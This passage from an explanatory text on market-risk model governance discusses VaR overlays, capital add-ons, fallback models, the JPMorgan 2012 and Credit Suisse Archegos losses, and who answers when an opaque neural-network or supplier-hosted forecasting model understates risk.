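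Suppose the network's VaR is always 20% too low, at $1.86 million, and the bank adds 25% every month. The adjusted figure is correct and has 2.5 exceptions a year, so nobody sees an urgent need to repair the network. A backtest of the unadjusted figure would show about eight. The overlay is also unlikely to work in a crisis. If volatility triples and the network's VaR rises no higher than $3.5 million, adding 25% gives $4.4 million, when the correct figure is $7.0 million. Losses would exceed the adjusted VaR on 7% of days. The bank should therefore backtest both figures and set a deadline for repairing the model or retiring it.

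Downward overlays are more dangerous. Suppose VaR is $2.6 million and the head of the desk argues that last month's crash was a unique event and makes the figure too high. A 10% reduction brings VaR down to $2.34 million and lets the traders hold $107 million of positions instead of $96 million. The argument may be right, but the head of the desk benefits from the lower figure. The desk should be able to propose an overlay but not approve one, and any reduction should need the validators' consent. The same should apply to replacing the whole model. In 2012, JPMorgan switched to a model that lowered one unit's reported VaR.

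If management wants the traders to take more risk, raising the limit for a few days is more honest than adjusting VaR, because everyone can see what the bank decided. The ECB expects such increases to be exceptional and closely monitored. A desk might also try to improve its record by changing how it calculates profit and loss. If such a change would bring an EU desk back within its exception limits, the European Commission requires the bank to notify its supervisor beforehand and supply a validation report.

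### Capital add-ons for missing risks

An overlay corrects a figure that looks wrong, whereas an add-on covers a known risk that the model leaves out, such as the difference in price between two classes of a company's shares. The ECB expects banks to list these risks and measure each one at least quarterly:

impact = capital figure with the risk in the model − capital figure without it

As best practice, the bank holds extra capital for any risk with an impact above 5% of the model's figure. If the positive impacts add up to more than 10%, it has to submit a plan to include some or all of the risks in the model.

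The modelled capital for the example book was $39.9 million, so the thresholds are about $2 million and $4 million. Suppose three missing risks would raise capital by $2.4 million, $1.2 million and $0.8 million, and a fourth would lower it by $1 million. Only the first exceeds the lower threshold and needs an add-on. The three increases total $4.4 million, or 11% of modelled capital, which exceeds the higher threshold, so the bank also needs a plan. It may not subtract the fourth risk's $1 million.

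A substantial risk can fall below the 5% threshold. If a book has a daily volatility of $1 million and the model omits an independent risk with a daily volatility of $0.3 million, including that risk raises total volatility to √(1² + 0.3²) = $1.044 million. The increase is only 4.4%, although the omitted risk is 30% as volatile as the rest of the book. If it stops being independent in a crisis, the bank has no capital set aside for it.

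The bank backtests VaR without the add-ons, so a risk missing from the model can still cause exceptions. Those exceptions are evidence that the model needs repair.

### The fallback model

The simplest fallback is historical simulation, but it would have made things worse in the bad fortnight. On the second Monday, its VaR, the third-largest loss in a 250-day window, would have been about $2.8 million, less than the failing network's $3.4 million. That would have let the traders hold $89 million of positions instead of the $50 million that the challenger allowed. A fallback has to be simple and also respond quickly to volatility, as Log-HAR and GARCH do.

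The reserve model should not share the network's dependencies. Log-HAR uses intraday prices, so if the network uses the same feed, one fault can disable both. GARCH needs only closing prices and can serve as a second reserve.

The switch should happen automatically when a trigger requires it. The head of market risk should also be able to order it at any time without a committee's approval, because an unnecessary switch usually just tightens limits for a few days. Returning to the network is riskier, so the validators and the chief risk officer should both have to agree to it. Traders should have no say in either decision.

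Switching to the challenger can occasionally loosen the limit. If the seeds' VaR estimates vary widely but have a median of $3.0 million, and the challenger's VaR is $2.4 million, switching raises the largest book allowed from $83 million to $104 million. The bank can prevent this by barring traders from adding positions until someone has found the cause of the spread.

The bank has to run the fallback model every day, even when it doesn't need it. A model that staff start up in a crisis may lack data for new positions, and has no stored forecasts to backtest. Staff also wouldn't know how far its VaR normally differs from the network's, so they couldn't have judged whether the 16% gap on the first Wednesday was unusual. Choosing a fallback during a crisis is also risky because standard models disagree most then, and the bank will be tempted to pick the one with the lowest VaR. Using the fallback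 to set limits for one ordinary day every quarter would show whether the switch works.

The bank needs the supervisor's permission to use the challenger for capital, because that would change the basic method. The official fallback is the standardised approach. An EU bank has to revert to it if, for example, the ES from the reduced set of risk factors falls below 75% of the ES from the full set and the bank does not correct this within two weeks, which the ECB counts as ten business days. ISDA estimates that market-risk capital for large US banks would be about 45% higher under the standardised approach than with approved internal models. A bank that relies on a network for capital therefore has to keep the standardised calculation ready and hold enough spare capital to absorb the increase.

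## Who answers when an opaque model is wrong

Triggers and fallback models protect a bank only if people act on them. Two of the largest trading losses of recent decades show how people can fail to act, although neither bank relied on deep learning.

### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in 2012

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs how a new VaR model helped the traders build these positions.

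Patrick Hagan, a quantitative analyst who worked with the traders, had never designed a VaR model before he built this one in about two months in late 2011. His supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran the trading operation, pressed him to finish quickly. In December, Martin-Artajo sent the head of the office a plan to cut its risk-weighted assets, which determine required capital, by $13 billion. More than half of the reduction was to come from changing risk models. Hagan and the traders had some evidence for their argument that the old models overstated risk. By Hagan's account, the bank's losses had not exceeded its 95% VaR once in the previous year, whereas a correct model would have produced about 12 such losses.

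On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million, but nobody ordered the traders to sell. A week later the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The request they approved included a prediction that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%. Dimon later told the subcommittee that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers' recommendation.

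The bank's Model Review Group approved the model on 30 January. It had found mathematical and operational problems and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set deadlines or completed the plans. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but this time the reviewers did little backtesting and did not compare the two models' results. The bank's own review, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, describes some evidence that the group hurried because of pressure from Martin-Artajo, who had told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

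For 27 January, the first day it covered, the new model gave a VaR of $66 million, while the old one gave $132 million. Managers had discussed lowering the office's limit to $70 million but left it at $95 million, equivalent to about $190 million under the old model. By the end of March, the traders had increased the portfolio's net size from $51 billion to $157 billion.

Hagan also ran the model himself, entering data by hand into several spreadsheets every day. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that one of them contained a formula error that lowered VaR. The formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the average is 2.5% and the relative change is 40%, but dividing by the sum gives 20%. The bank's review concluded that the error probably halved the model's estimate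 of volatility. On the example book, that would reduce VaR from $2.33 million to $1.16 million.

Several people asked questions, but none of them stopped the trading. A former chief risk officer of the bank asked in an email why the office's VaR was so high, and took no further action. The OCC received copies of emails about the model change and asked nothing. In early March, the bank's central modelling team used a separate measure to estimate that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year of severe stress. The office's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the figures looked like "garbage". The eventual loss was almost exactly that large. The match was partly luck, because the measure describes an extreme case, but the team had correctly attributed the rise in risk to the traders' new positions. The bank withdrew Hagan's model in May.

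The office's own risk staff were in a weak position to object. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the bank found that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built their positions. The board stated in JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, that Dimon "bears ultimate responsibility" for the failures behind the losses, and it halved his pay for the year to $11.5 million. The bank also replaced the office's senior managers and took back as much pay as it could from those most closely involved.

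### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 on one client, Archegos, although the bank's risk systems had detected the danger. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares without requiring it to buy them. It gave the bank a deposit, called margin, as protection in case Archegos could not pay. When a few of its largest positions fell sharply in March 2021, Archegos defaulted, and the margin was far too small to cover the bank's losses.

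Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss for the bank's board, describes how the bank repeatedly gave way to Archegos, its client. In 2019 the bank cut the margin on new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so it shrank as a share of the position when prices rose. On a $100 million swap, a margin of $7.5 million falls to 3.75% of the position if the shares double in price. The bank had the right to demand more margin when a holding became too large to sell easily, but it never used this right, even though Archegos's holdings regularly reached that point.

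Credit Suisse had two groups to watch for such problems. A risk unit inside the business set the margin, and a separate credit-risk department set limits on how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted. Archegos exceeded those limits persistently and by large amounts. Some employees raised concerns. In 2020 the head of the business's risk unit died, and the bank gave the job to someone who had handled Archegos as a salesperson. Paul, Weiss found no fraud or ill intent and concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous".

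Fortune (2021) reports that Credit Suisse dismissed nine people, disciplined nearly two dozen and cancelled or recovered $70 million in bonuses. But it was hard to establish who had been in charge. According to Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster*, two co-heads each believed the other ran the business. US rules also required the board or chief executive of the units that held the swaps to review quarterly reports on their risks. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that the Paul, Weiss report does not mention this duty.

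JPMorgan's staff replaced the measure that showed a problem, while Credit Suisse's staff kept theirs and did not act on it. A more accurate or readable model might have helped JPMorgan, but it would not have helped Credit Suisse, where the people in charge already had the information they needed.

### What opacity adds

Hagan's spreadsheets were in practice opaque to the people who depended on them, even though they were not a neural network. Hagan told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he had never fully understood the old model and so did not know exactly why his own model gave lower results. A model can therefore be opaque because nobody has taken the time to understand it, but a large network may remain opaque even after people take that time.

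A model's opacity matters most after a loss. JPMorgan's investigators could open a spreadsheet and find the wrong divisor. A neural network can understate VaR without any such mistake if the weights that fitted calm years do not fit a crisis. Investigators can show that the forecast was too low, but they may not find anything that anyone did wrong.

Opacity also weakens validators before the loss. If a trader claims that a new network's lower VaR is more accurate, the validator has no implausible parameter to point to and may be able to say only that the evidence is not convincing. That is harder to defend when a senior trader is pressing for a decision. However, some warning signs are visible in any model. VaR halved at JPMorgan while the positions stayed the same, and a reviewer can demand an explanation for that without seeing the formulas.

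Errors that lower VaR also tend to last longer than errors that raise it. Law professor James Kwak, cited in Business Insider, observed that a bank will react to a mistake that makes its risk look too high but may not notice one that makes it look too low. Frequent retraining can turn this uneven scrutiny into a downward bias in VaR. The ten seeds in the validation example gave VaR figures from $2.0 million to $2.9 million, with a mean of $2.35 million. Suppose traders complain whenever the figure is above $2.3 million, and the developers respond by retraining with a new seed. The six figures that draw no complaint have a mean of $2.18 million, which is 7% lower. The bias could arise even if every complaint were sincere and every retraining followed the approved procedure.

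### One loss on the example book

Suppose the bank uses a VaR forecast from a foundation model on a supplier's server to limit the size of the example book. The correct VaR is $2.33 million. One weekend the supplier changes the weights, and on Monday the model's VaR is $1.80 million, although the market has not changed. The $2.5 million limit now allows a book of $139 million, and the traders buy another $39 million of positions. Two weeks later, the book loses 6%, or $8.3 million, in a day.

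With a correct VaR, the traders could have held at most $107 million and would have lost no more than $6.4 million. The wrong forecast therefore accounts for at least $1.9 million of the loss. The rest came from a risk the bank accepted when it set the limit.

| Who | What they did | Their defence | What the defence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Let the system use whichever version the supplier was running | The supplier changed the model without warning | A few fixed test cases each morning would have revealed the change |
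| Validator | Approved the model on condition that the bank install a version check, which it never did | The approval was conditional | The condition had no deadline, and the validator never followed it up |
| Trader | Bought $39 million of positions | The book stayed within its limit | The trader saw VaR drop in an unchanged market and told nobody |
| Chief risk officer | Saw that VaR was 23% below the challenger's and waived the warning | Nobody could say which model was wrong | Under the bank's policy, the higher figure sets the limit in that case |
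| Board | Accepted a quarterly report that rated the model as sound | Nobody told the directors about the waiver | They had never asked for a list of waivers |
| Supplier | Released new weights that were more accurate on average | The contract excludes use for trading limits | The supplier knew that banks used the forecasts for this purpose |
| Supervisor | Reviewed the bank's list of models the year before | The bank needs no permission for a model that only sets limits | The examiner did not ask how the bank controls suppliers' changes |

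Each defence is partly true, and five of the seven rely on what someone else did or failed to do. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to find anyone whose own contribution seems to justify the blame.

One way to assign responsibility using the table is to ask who, acting alone, could have prevented the extra $1.9 million loss with the information and authority they had at the time. The chief risk officer bears most of the responsibility, having had the clearest warning and been able to prevent the loss by following the policy. The developer and the validator could also have prevented it, but they had no sign that anything had gone wrong that Monday. The trader had a sign but no authority over the model. The directors and the examiner were too far removed to stop this particular loss,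 but they answer for whether the bank had a system in which somebody would stop it. We can make all these judgements without explaining why the new weights produced $1.80 million.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines cause losses for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. A programmer who writes a rule can read it, predict its effects and change it. When a machine learns, its behaviour comes partly from data that the programmer did not choose and may never have seen, and a neural network stores what it learns in weights that nobody can read as rules. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what the machine will do. Matthias concluded that society must either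 give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap that its moral practice and laws do not yet cover.

The argument fits some features of a VaR network. A developer who trains an LSTM does not decide that VaR will level off at $4 million. Nobody chooses a random seed for its effect on the model in a crisis, even though one seed gives $2.0 million and another gives $2.9 million. If people are responsible for the loss only if they could have predicted this particular error, there may be nobody to blame.

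The usual reply is that people answer for their own decisions to approve the model and rely on it. To be answerable, the chief risk officer needed to know only that networks sometimes fail, that two models disagreed by 23%, and that a safer limit was available, and did not need to foresee which error the network would make. Not understanding the model is no excuse, because the bank knew it could not read the network when it chose to use it, which if anything was a reason for more caution. Banks already apply this principle to managers, who cannot see into a trader's mind but still answer for hiring the trader, setting the limits and checking the positions.

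A defender of Matthias can reply that this covers only cases in which somebody was careless. Suppose the validators test the network thoroughly, the challenger model gives similar results, every alarm works, and the book still loses $8 million because both models missed the same change in the market. Nobody made an unreasonable decision. But banks have always had such losses. Even when a 99% VaR is correct, losses will exceed it two or three times a year without anybody being to blame. The bank's shareholders bear these losses because they also receive the profits. Blame, the duty to explain and the duty to pay can fall on different people, so somebody can still answer for a loss that is nobody's fault. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci made a similar point in 2021, when they divided the responsibility gap into four gaps, only one of which concerns blame.

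The danger in the reply is that the bank will blame whoever was closest to the model. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system despite having little control over it. A desk's risk manager who has five minutes each morning to accept a VaR figure, and no power to change it, is in this position. A person can answer for relying on a model only if they have a real alternative, such as the authority to switch to the challenger model.

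On balance, the reply is convincing for banks, because VaR networks do not act alone and people decide in advance what follows from each figure. The gap Matthias described becomes more serious as a bank removes those decisions, for example by letting software retrain the network, raise the limit and buy positions without human approval. Even then, somebody decided to set the system up that way, and the practical problem is making sure the bank knows who did.

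### Naming someone in advance

UK law requires banks to name the people responsible before anything goes wrong. Since 2016 each senior manager has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, but it has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Under supervisory statement SS1/23, one senior manager should also be accountable for the bank's whole framework for managing model risk.

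The reasonable-steps test suits opaque models because it concerns the manager's conduct rather than the network's weights. In the example, waiving a warning without finding its cause would be hard to defend. But a trading loss is not in itself a breach of a rule, so the regulator would first have to show that the bank's controls fell short of the rules. Naming one person as responsible can encourage others to stop paying attention, or lead the named manager to demand paperwork that protects them in an investigation but does not improve the model.

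EU law puts the main duty on the management body, which broadly means the board and the top executives. It must approve the bank's risk policies and is accountable for how the bank carries them out. If a bank calculates market-risk capital with its own model, its management body and senior managers must also be actively involved in controlling risk. Managers with enough authority to order traders to reduce their positions must review the daily reports. When a group decides together, its members can avoid individual responsibility, as the two co-heads at Credit Suisse showed. A directive that member states had to apply from January 2026 therefore requires banks to write down the individual duties of their top executives and heads of control functions. This brings the EU's rules closer to the UK's.

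The US has moved in the other direction. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a consultancy's note, explains that the April 2026 guidance removed SR 11-7's explicit expectations of boards and the term "model owner". In the guidance itself, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still favour clear roles with well-defined accountability, and they identify the conflict of interest between developers and validators as something to manage. But they leave the bank to decide who is responsible and how senior those people should be.

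One argument for leaving boards out is that directors meet a few times a year and cannot judge the design of an LSTM, so asking them to approve one may produce a signature without scrutiny. Patomak expects that banks with substantial model risk may keep their boards involved anyway. A director also doesn't need to understand a network to ask why VaR has halved. After the 2012 losses, JPMorgan's board decided that its risk committee needed more systematic reports on model approvals and on responses to serious limit breaches. A large US bank could omit such reports today without departing from anything explicit in the guidance, although directors still have duties under company law.

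### The dispute over supervisory criticism

Supervisors can make a bank name someone responsible and correct a fault, but only if they are free to object. In 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve formal criticisms for violations of law and for practices that could materially harm a bank's financial condition. Law360 reported that Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, asked in October 2026 for this higher threshold to be scrapped.

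Supporters of a higher threshold for issuing criticisms argue that examiners had been spending too much time on procedures and documents, and that banks responded by improving their paperwork. A bank with dozens of open criticisms may treat a missing signature as urgently as a faulty VaR model. With fewer criticisms, managers would know which ones matter.

JPMorgan's case shows that a threshold based on financial harm could miss a serious failure of governance that does little damage to a bank's overall condition. In November 2012 the OCC concluded that the bank's management of VaR models was an unsafe and unsound practice, but by then the bank had already lost $6.2 billion. If an examiner had objected in January, the bank could have replied that one office's VaR model was no threat to a company with $2.4 trillion of assets. Even the final loss was only about 0.3% of those assets, and the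 bank still earned a record $21.3 billion that year.

But the case also suggests that freer criticism would not have been enough. The OCC had the emails about the new model in January 2012, and no threshold prevented it from asking questions. Its head capital markets examiner later called the way the bank had put the model into operation "shocking". Examiners need the right to object early, as well as the time and skill to recognise a suspicious model change. A sensible threshold would be based on how much a bank could lose if the model were badly wrong, as well as what it has lost so far.

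### When the model comes from a supplier

A bank remains responsible for how it uses a model it has bought. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes banks fully responsible for meeting their obligations when they use outside technology services. UK regulators have also held an individual responsible in this way. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready.

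The bank can try to recover its loss from the supplier, but contracts usually limit the amount. Suppose the supplier in the example charges $200,000 a year and accepts liability only up to one year's fees. Even if the bank proves that the supplier broke a promise to give notice of changes, it recovers only about a tenth of the $1.9 million. This limit gives the supplier little financial reason to worry about the bank's losses. A higher limit would give it more reason, but the supplier would charge for the added liability or refuse to let banks use the model for trading limits.

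The bank may therefore benefit more from negotiating for information than for compensation. A contract requiring the supplier to give 30 days' notice of new weights, and to keep the old version available in the meantime, would have prevented the extra loss in the example. A small bank may be unable to get such terms, especially if only two or three suppliers offer a suitable model. It can then download a model with public weights or do without a model.

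Dependence on a few suppliers also creates a risk that no single bank answers for. Suppose 20 banks each have a 5% chance a year of a serious fault in their VaR model. If the faults are independent, one bank a year is affected on average, and the chance of five or more being affected in the same year is about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same supplier's model and share its faults, the average is the same, but each year there is a 5% chance that all 20 are affected at once.

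Only public authorities can see the whole pattern and act on it. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU authorities can designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system and oversee them directly. The UK Treasury has a similar power, and US bank regulators may examine companies that perform certain services for banks. These powers were designed mainly for services such as cloud computing. They probably cover a forecasting model that runs on a supplier's server, but probably not publicly available weights that a hundred banks have downloaded, because nobody is providing a continuing service. Supervisors could still ask every bank which foundation models it uses and for which positions, and compare the answers.

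### Records for an investigator

To apply any of these rules, an investigator must know what people knew and decided at the time. Paul, Weiss collected more than 10 million documents and conducted over 80 interviews to reconstruct the Archegos loss. A bank can make this work much easier by keeping a few specific records as events happen.

| Record | Question it answers in the example |
|---|---|
| The weights, code and inputs behind each forecast | Can anyone reproduce the VaR of $1.80 million? |
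| Each day's forecasts from the network and the challenger | When did the two diverge, and what would the limit have allowed? |
| Every condition of approval, with an owner and a deadline | Who was supposed to install the version check? |
| Every warning, with who received it and how they responded | Who knew that the network's VaR was 23% below the challenger's? |
| Every waiver and change of limit, with who asked for it and why | Did the traders ask the chief risk officer to waive the warning? |
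| The supplier's contract and notices | Did the supplier have to announce the new weights, and did it? |
| Who held which authority on each date | Who could have switched to the challenger that Monday? |

A bank can easily store every version of a model this size. The 200 million weights of TimesFM take up about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, so a bank could save a new version every week for a year in about 42 gigabytes. When the model runs on a supplier's server, the bank usually cannot copy the weights, but it can save every input and output, along with the results of its regular test cases.

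People may avoid leaving records of decisions that could embarrass them. In March 2012 Hagan emailed about dividing the office's positions between two capital models to minimise the capital requirement. A colleague from the bank's central modelling group phoned to warn him that the subject was sensitive and he should not put such things in email. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could quote the conversation only because British rules required banks to record calls about trading. A bank that wants honest records has to treat a written objection as part of the job, not as evidence of disloyalty.

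The record should therefore include disagreement. If a validator thinks a model needs to run alongside the old one for three months and the bank approves it after three days, the file should contain the objection, the name of the person who overruled it and the reason. This protects the validator and makes anyone overruling an objection think about having to defend the decision later. The bank should store the file where neither traders nor developers can alter it.
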